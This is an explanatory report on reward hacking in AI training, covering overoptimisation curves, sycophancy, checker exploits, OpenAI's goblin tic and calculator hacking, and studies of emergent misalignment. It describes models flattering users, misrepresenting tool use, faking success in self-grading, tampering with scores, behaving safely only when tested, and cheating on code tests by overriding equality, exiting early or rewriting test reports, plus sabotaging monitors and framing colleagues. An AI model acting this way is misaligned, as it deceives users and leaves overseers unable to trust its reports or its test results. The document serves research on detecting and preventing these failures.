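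Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. A stochastic policy can mix behaviours in any proportion, so the agent can nearly always score higher on the proxy by scoring slightly lower on the goal. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite. Almost any practical proxy is hackable under this definition, but the definition covers only whether such a trade is possible, not how large the loss would be or whether training would lead to it.

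A more capable agent can learn a wider range of policies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on deliberately flawed rewards. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and in some cases behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability. In one simulation of cars joining a motorway, the proxy was average speed and the goal was a short average journey time. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, while larger ones learned to hold cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left some drivers waiting. Tests on a weaker agent could therefore miss a fault that a stronger one would exploit.

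### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, then scored the results with the large one.

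The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. This moves the distribution of answers away from that of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far, as the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward closely followed

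$$R(d) = d\,(A - Bd)$$

where $A$ sets the initial gain, $B$ sets how quickly the proxy's faults catch up, and the starting model scores zero. The slope is $A - 2Bd$, so the peak comes at $d = A/2B$. With illustrative values of $A = 1$ and $B = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| $d$ | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
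| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

At $d = 4$, selection has produced no net gain, although the proxy score of the chosen answer has kept rising. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, $d(A - B\ln d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparison data delayed the decline. The specific coefficients are outdated because they come from 2022 models.

For the true reward to fall, some answers must score very highly and also be bad, so the proxy's errors have to depend on what is in the answer. Noise alone would not produce this curve. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both have the same bell-shaped spread around zero. On average, half of the winning answer's score would then be quality and half luck, so choosing from more answers would keep raising the true quality, at half the rate of the proxy score.

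### Flattery, length and formatting

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes in the update had each looked helpful, but OpenAI thought together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

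Giving a sound reward less weight can change which behavior a system learns, even if the reward itself stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.78 to 0.62. If the main reward has only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66.

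OpenAI's standard evaluations and its trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model. The user trial was a weak safeguard because people who like flattery in training data will probably like it in a trial too.

Reward models score answers partly on their appearance. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary human-feedback training on the models of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that reward models, human raters and GPT-4 all tended to favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. These features help in some answers, but a reward model can learn to favour them without learning when they help. Suppose it adds 0.2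 points for a bulleted list. Under the usual formula for converting scores to probabilities, an answer with a list then has a 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer without one. That advantage is small, but it applies to almost every question, so training can still make lists far more common.

Newer reward models still have this weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, which means that much of what training had improved was the wording.

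### Language models in a grid

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) recreates the boat race for language models. It uses AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, and presents each grid as text without explaining the aim. In the games about faulty rewards, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted.

In Boat Race, the agent earns points by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the intended goal is to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the two largest sizes, the observed reward settled at about +22 and the hidden reward ended near zero, although a skilled agent could get about 50. The same models showed no such gap before training.

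Driving proper laps earned slightly more observed reward than this trick. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, drove proper laps with no training on the game and got an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden reward of 48.42. The reward was flawed because it barely distinguished the two policies. The smaller models also explored poorly, and they stayed with the trick because they found it immediately and never sampled a full lap.

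Scores from untrained models are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini also got stuck stepping back and forth, but its hidden reward of 12.66 was higher than its observed reward of 9.43. In a game about safe interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an item to collect.

In another game, Absent Supervisor, the observed reward deducts points for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always deducts them. After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden one. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise this gap, but the hidden reward also rose well above its starting level. Training on the observed reward made the agents better at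 the task, but it also left them with a habit of taking the short cut when the supervisor was absent.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies in some or all of the games without changing the reward itself. Giving each step its own credit made no difference because the models never tried the better route, so there was nothing to credit. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the habit, and showing the model ten past steps instead of two did not help. A small entropy bonus had no useful effect on the bad habits, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

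Models also learned bad behaviour from a sound reward. In Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are the same, yet most of the models learned to walk into the water. The game deducts a point for each step and ends when the model drowns, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering without finding the goal. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum.

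### Random and systematic checker errors

Programs that check answers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Language models acting as judges tend instead to accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

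Let $\rho^+$ be the rate of false positives, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $\rho^-$ the rate of false negatives, the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1 - \rho^-$. The advantage of being correct is therefore

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When both rates are 20%, $J = 0.6$. Correct answers still earn more reward than wrong ones, and the theory predicts that the model learns the right thing at about 60% of the normal pace. At $J = 0$ it should learn nothing, and below zero it should get worse.

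Experiments broadly agree with the formula, except that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.85% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed.

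A model can learn to exploit a checker's errors when they depend on the answer itself. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four attempts at each sum.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, after a delay.

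Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to add the word. Every answer in a group then earned full marks, which left no advantage to learn from, and the model stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report that it got 64.3% of the sums right on a single attempt, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model wrote Python code that it could not run and made up the output.

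To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantage of all the answers containing a trigger, which they call the trigger's *conditional advantage*. Advantages average zero overall, so multiplying this quantity by the trigger's frequency gives the covariance between the trigger and true success. In tests with many three-token phrases, common triggers that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse. Triggers that tended to accompany correct answers led to a plateau, including some that started out rare. Rare triggers that tended to accompany wrong answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

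A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the damage it will do. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that accepted answers within a tolerance above or below the correct one, and training plateaued. They then removed the tolerance on one side, which made the checker strictly more accurate. The results got worse, particularly for OLMo, probably because the one-sided tolerance encouraged answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

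These faults were artificial and the task was simple, but similar failures occur with real judges. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi, stock openings could fool the judge, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly onto empty answers, which the judge accepted, while the other five used the same faulty judge and did not collapse. A systematic fault can therefore look like a coincidence when a run is repeated with a different seed, because the policy has to produce the exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

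## Rewarded habits that spread to other tasks and later models

A reward for one kind of task can change what a model does on others, because the same parameters produce all its answers. It can also affect later models if developers train them on the earlier model's output. In the best-documented example, which was harmless, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often from late 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional personality that produced only a small share of ChatGPT's responses.

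### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

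With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated in responses to people who had selected a personality called Nerdy. The part of its prompt that OpenAI published asks for playful language but doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing mentions by responses for each group gives

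$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response. A third of the goblins still came from conversations without the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare pairs of reinforcement learning outputs for the same task, where only one output contained "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the output with the creature word higher. This percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was, but it need not have been large, since a small advantage compounds over many updates.

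OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't rule out another explanation. The model may have mentioned goblins mainly when it was being especially playful, and the reward may have favoured the playful style, which the developers wanted, rather than the word itself. The word would spread in either case, but rescoring the same outputs with "goblin" replaced by a duller word would separate the two explanations. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

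The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not directly explain the other third of goblin mentions, which occurred without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

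Such a transfer is plausible because the model uses the same parameters with and without the prompt. Suppose the word appears in 1% of outputs with the prompt and 0.01% without it, and training adds 1.1 to its log-odds in both settings. Both frequencies then roughly triple, to about 3% and 0.03%. OpenAI measured an equal relative rise in both settings, as one would expect if training had made the word more likely everywhere by the same factor. This doesn't completely rule out another reward that favoured goblins without the prompt, although the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out in the audit.

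### Goblins as training data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. The drop is weak evidence that the model itself changed, because if two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from that personality, retiring it would remove most of them anyway.

GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

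OpenAI attributes the tic's return to a feedback loop. The reward makes a playful style more common. Some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, so it appears in more rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce it.

The evidence for this last step is a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The model therefore had creature words to imitate, but the search doesn't show how much of the habit's return they caused, because GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the old reward before OpenAI removed it. Training a second model without those examples would have helped to settle this, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

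Imitation alone should roughly preserve a word's frequency, so a loop that increases it also needs selection. Suppose a model writes 10,000 rollouts, of which 100 contain "goblin", and developers keep the best-scoring tenth for fine-tuning. If a rollout with the word is twice as likely as average to be kept, 20 of the 1,000 chosen examples contain it, and the word's frequency has doubled from 1% to 2%. A new model that imitates these examples accurately will start at 2% without receiving the reward itself. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose its examples, but developers commonly select for quality.

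Later training can also start from this higher frequency. Removing the reward is then not enough, because the habit is also in the training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing the creature words.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. For instance, if a user asked how many litres of water a household uses in a year, the model might enter a multiplication in the browser and then present the result as something it had looked up. Even if the arithmetic was correct, the user would be misled about where the answer came from.

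OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking. Presumably some part of training rewarded use of the web tool without checking what the model used it for. In GPT-5.1, calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, which covered several models in the GPT-5 series. It was also the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it analysed.

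The next model seemed to do better. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less than GPT-5.1. That figure combines many behaviours, including invented citations and false claims about background work, so it doesn't show how far calculator hacking itself had fallen. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports calculator hacking separately, at 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2.

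OpenAI checked for the habit before launching its next release. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among the deceptive behaviours tested, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". To estimate how often these behaviours would occur, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 write the final response instead. It concluded that the release was unlikely to increase misaligned behaviour very significantly.

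This was wrong for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after the launch and settled on a new forecast before looking at the real data. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the rate for GPT-5.2. The increase between models is unlikely to be due to chance, because the samples contained about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, which implies roughly 22 and 250 cases. The habit was still rare, at about one response in 2,800.

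Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. They suspect the main problem was the software they used to generate the responses, which differed from the live product's. If so, GPT-5.4 had the habit all along but showed it much less in the test setting. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the habit was nearly gone.

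The figures also don't show how GPT-5.4 acquired calculator hacking. The model could have inherited the habit from earlier outputs, as OpenAI thinks happened with the goblins, or learned it again from a similar reward. The cause is hard to work out afterwards from a commercial model, but easier to study in an experiment where researchers control both the loophole and the later training.

### Four games with loopholes

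IBM researchers and their colleagues presented such an experiment, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. It uses four "vulnerability games", training tasks that each have a deliberate loophole and no instruction to exploit it. IBM Research describes the games in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

- **Conditional compliance.** The model received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. It learned to behave safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use.
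- **Self-grading.** The model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, it learned to claim success regardless.
- **Proxy metric.** The reward for a summary depended on how many word sequences it shared with a reference text. The model learned to copy text, which raised the score without making a better summary.
- **Reward tampering.** The model submitted code inside a structured file that also had a field for the score. It learned to change the score.

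In the self-grading game, weak oversight can reward dishonesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting a mistake earns 0, while a false claim of success earns 1 if nobody checks it and −1 if someone does. If the chance of an audit is $a$, a false claim earns $(1-a) - a = 1 - 2a$ on average. Lying therefore earns more than admitting the mistake whenever audits cover less than half the answers.

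According to IBM Research, models found the loopholes in the conditional-compliance and self-grading games by chance, and training then led them to exploit those loopholes more. The proxy metric rewarded copying from the start. Ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved while the exploit spread, so a developer watching only those scores could miss it.

The researchers then tested whether a model that had learned one exploit would use another without further training, and whether it would discover another more quickly. According to the paper's abstract, the exploits "transfer in structured but limited ways". This is a safer description than IBM Research's, which calls them broadly generalisable skills.

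Student models also began to cheat more when the researchers fine-tuned them on the output of a teacher that had learned to cheat. This supports the step that OpenAI could only infer in the goblin story, at least for the kinds of behaviour in these games. In several cases, an exploit persisted more in a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than in one that had learned it by imitation. A habit may therefore be easier to remove from a student than from the model that first acquired it.

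### Whether cheating leads to wider misconduct

Goblins and copied summaries are fairly narrow habits. Training on one kind of bad behaviour can also have a more serious effect, *emergent misalignment*, in which the model behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first reported it in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could also cause it.

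Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the Anthropic experiment and their attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute. MacDiarmid and colleagues first told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests. In one version they put this information in the prompt, and in the other they trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that described the cheats. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where three cheats would work:

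- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds;
- ending the program with a success code before the tests run;
- adding a file that changes the test report to "passed".

After the models had learned to cheat, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave them six tests unrelated to passing programming exercises. Some consisted of questions about the model's goals and its views on AI alignment, or open-ended questions from the insecure-code study. In others, the model could disrupt a monitoring system, frame a colleague or accept an encrypted offer of help to escape its developer's control. The models became misaligned across these tests. Training on the documents alone had not caused this, which suggests that the misalignment came from learning to cheat.

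### The reproduction with open models

Golechha and colleagues could not tell whether this result depended on Anthropic's private models and training methods, so they rebuilt the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The tasks were competition programming problems, which they filtered until Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%. The models therefore rarely succeeded honestly, but the same three cheats worked every time.

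In the prompted version, the system prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway. In the document version, the researchers trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents and then gave it no hints. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Golechha and colleagues also changed the tests, because the original judge sometimes counted confused or evasive answers as misaligned. They dropped the question about goals, which many open models simply deflected, and the encrypted offer, which most could not decipher. A stricter judge then scored the remaining four. These are the rates of misaligned answers for some of the models that learned to cheat:

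| Model and version | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2% | 3% | 7% | 27% |
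| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3% | 1% | 18% | 4% |

The 65% is striking, but most of the other numbers are low. Framing a colleague accounts for most of the misalignment in the Olmo models, and the two runs of Olmo 7B differ by 26 points on that test. The first run's overall score is 12.8%, which is lower than the average of its four results, apparently because it counts the two dropped tests as zero.

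Golechha and colleagues gave other copies the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled, to separate the effect of cheating from that of training in general. In the document version, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than the copy trained without cheats. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because the copy trained without cheats had also become slightly more misaligned.

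The documents about cheating also made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect that had not appeared in Anthropic's experiments. Some of these models' misconduct may therefore come from the documents rather than from rewards for cheating.

For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment. The model's overall score rose by only about 4 percentage points. Because the model barely responds to the original method, its low score after reward hacking is less surprising.

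The researchers also noticed that some models reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted a cheat without admitting it. This was more common when training included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting policy. Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment with the penalty in Olmo 32B and suggested that the model might have memorised the cheats without thinking of them as cheating. In the prompted version of Olmo 7B, though, the overall scores were almost the same, at 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with a penalty of 0.02. The link between the penalty and misleading reasoning is based on very few runs.

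### Reinforcement learning without hints

In both experiments, the researchers told the models about the cheats in advance. Another team skipped this step and trained GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning alone on a wide range of programming tasks with loopholes. The models had to find the cheats themselves, and many of these cheats depended on the details of the task.

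Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, and once found a way to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, mostly ones that resembled the training or had an obvious score to exploit. On other unfamiliar tasks, they tried one idea and gave up, or never looked for a loophole.

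On Anthropic's six tests, however, the cheating models showed almost no misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before the training. The team also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt partway through training that strongly condemned cheating. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, but results on the wider tests hardly changed.

### Why the results differ

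| | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 |
| Source of the cheats | Documents or prompt | Documents, prompt or both | The model's own exploration |
| Tasks | Production coding tasks | Competition problems | Varied coding tasks |
| Wider misconduct | Consistent | Uneven | Almost none |

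The documents may well contribute to the misalignment. They present reward hacking as one recognisable kind of behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat may connect its own conduct with what else it has read about misbehaving AI. A model that discovers the cheats one at a time might learn only a set of useful tricks. But the documents can't be essential, because both Anthropic and the UK institute saw some misalignment when only the prompt described the cheats.

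The choice of model probably matters more. GPT-OSS 120B is the only model in both open experiments, and its two results largely agree. In the UK institute's prompted version, it learned to cheat with a minimal increase in misalignment. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, its misalignment score fell. Still, both GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour.

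Golechha and colleagues suggest that training a model to have a consistent character could strengthen the effect. A model with a clear sense of itself might go from "I am doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", a connection that a model barely able to state its own name might not make. They didn't test this. It could explain the stronger result at Anthropic, but so could several other differences, including the private training data and the size of the models.

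The researchers also expected a greater variety of cheats to produce more misalignment, because a model can memorise three cheats but might have to learn a general tendency to exploit the scorer if the set is varied. The experiment without hints is evidence against this, since it had far more variety and found almost no wider misconduct. But it also lacked the documents and used different tasks, so variety could still matter under other conditions.

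Some of the disagreement may come from the tests, because a model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in use. In a small trial with Olmo 32B, Golechha and colleagues found that telling a cheating model it was under evaluation reduced its misaligned answers more than asking it to behave ethically did.

The evidence that reward hacking spreads to similar tasks is fairly good, since this spread appeared both in the vulnerability games and in the experiment without hints. The evidence that it spreads to sabotage or framing colleagues depends much more on the model and the set-up. Training the same model on the same tasks, with and without the documents, would be more informative than another comparison between different laboratories' models.

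## Finding a habit and tracing its cause

A developer who suspects a habit has to find out whether it exists, whether it does anything useful and which reward produced it. The developer also needs to know whether the model is repeating a fixed routine or choosing outputs it predicts will score well, because only the second behavior would change as soon as the model predicted a different kind of scoring.

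### Is there a habit?

The simplest check is to sample replies from successive versions of a model, count how often the trait occurs, and break the counts down by user group or product. A rise between versions suggests that something in training changed. An uneven spread across groups or products shows where to look for the cause, as it did with the goblins and the Nerdy personality.

A modest rise in misbehaviour between model versions is weak evidence of a habit, because rates can also change for other reasons. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the typical rate varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Only the largest shifts tended to coincide with a new model.

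OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, avoids part of this problem by testing a new model on old conversations. The developer takes real conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, while language-model graders count the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts, which the developer can check after release by running the same graders on real traffic.

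Simulated conversations are also hard to recognise as tests. In a study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations as tests, but only about 5% of both real and simulated conversations.

They tested the method on three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. In three of their six misses, the difficult prompts had produced no extremist content from either model, so they predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The comparison across all 27 cases is probably a better guide to practice, since nobody knows before a release which rates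 will change a lot.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Williams and colleagues preregistered a test comparing their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. They did better in the 11 categories where rates really changed, coming closer in 8 of them.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, because the users' messages were now the right ones. Most of the largest errors did, including the large error in the forecast for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

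The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents that edit files and call other software. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked the code and records. Rare behaviour is a harder problem, because a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing something that happens once in 10 million.

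Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on these old chats at a rate similar to the real one. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work than for the others.

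### Does the behaviour do any work?

One way to test whether a behaviour helps is to remove it and see what gets worse, as in the forced-answer test on the loan model. But the removal itself can make results worse. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems, and deleting "let me check" from its solutions lowers this to 66%. The phrase seems to add four points. But if deleting another harmless phrase of the same length lowers accuracy to 67%, then most of the loss comes from the editing, and "let me check" adds only about one point. With separate samples of 1,000 problems, chance alone typically produces a difference of about two points, so the one-point effect is doubtful.

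A behaviour can also have effects that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, a paragraph that doesn't change the answer may help a reader follow the answer or may impress a grader.

The developer can instead change the cue that the behaviour may depend on, for example by moving the coin in CoinRun or comparing a model's replies with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the behaviour disappears when the cue changes, it depended on that cue. If it persists, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be responding to another cue that the developer didn't think to change.

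Breaking the link between behaviour and reward takes more effort because it requires further training. A developer could train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint and, for one of them, replace the word "goblin" with "problem" before the grader scores each output. Suppose the word appears in 10% of outputs at the start. If it rises to 20% in the ordinary copy and stays near 10% in the other, the grader was rewarding the word. If it rises equally in both, the word is probably accompanying something else that earns reward. The developer would need several runs of each kind to allow for drift. They could learn little from the result about whether the word is useful, since even a useless habit can persist after it stops being rewarded.

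### Which reward produced it?

Training often adds together several rewards, such as one for correctness and another for style. A paired-output audit compares how each of them treats the trait:

1. Collect many outputs for the same task from the training run, and separate those with the trait from those without it.
2. Score every output with each source of reward separately.
3. For each source, subtract the average score without the trait from the average score with it.
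4. Repeat this for many tasks and look for sources that consistently favour the trait.

OpenAI traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward with this kind of audit. Comparing outputs for the same task, as GRPO does, keeps easy tasks from distorting the result.

The differences can be added up. Let $w_k$ be the weight of reward source $k$, $D_k$ its score difference from step 3, and $f$ the share of outputs with the trait. The covariance between the trait and the total reward on that task is then

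$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, z) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k D_k$$

so each source contributes in proportion to $w_k D_k$. Here is an invented example:

| Reward source | Weight | Score difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Playful style | 0.2 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Outputs with the trait score 0.05 higher in total because of the style reward, even though that reward has the smallest weight. Apollo's Trait Selection Decomposition framework is a more formal attempt to separate such pressures.

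The audit still can't show that a reward responds to the trait itself. In an example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), negative responses also contain more typos, so a reward model that only penalises typos appears to penalise negativity. Playfulness may have confounded the goblin audit in a similar way.

A language model can rewrite each reply without the trait so that it can be scored again, but the rewrite usually changes other things too, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice, first removing the trait and then putting it back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Typos are corrected in both, so the effect of correcting them cancels out.

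Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 for a goblin and 0.10 for tidy prose, and an untidy reply with a goblin scores 0.80. The rewriter removes the goblin but also tidies the prose, so the new reply scores 0.85. Comparing these two scores would suggest that goblins lower the score. When the rewriter puts the goblin back into the tidied reply, it scores 0.90. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.05, which is the goblin's actual effect.

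Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the trait, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption could easily fail for goblins. If the rewriter also makes a sentence more playful whenever it inserts the word "goblin", the method will attribute the effect of the playfulness to the word.

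The direction of the edit also matters. Removing a goblin from a whimsical story may change the story's score by a different amount than adding one to a tax guide would change the guide's. To explain why existing goblin replies scored well, the developer should start with those replies and remove the goblins.

Together, the two measurements can separate the causes. If outputs with the word score higher, rewriting shows whether the word itself adds to the score. If it does, the reward favours the word. If it doesn't, the word is appearing alongside something else that raises the score, and the developer should look for that.

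### Auditing a model from the outside

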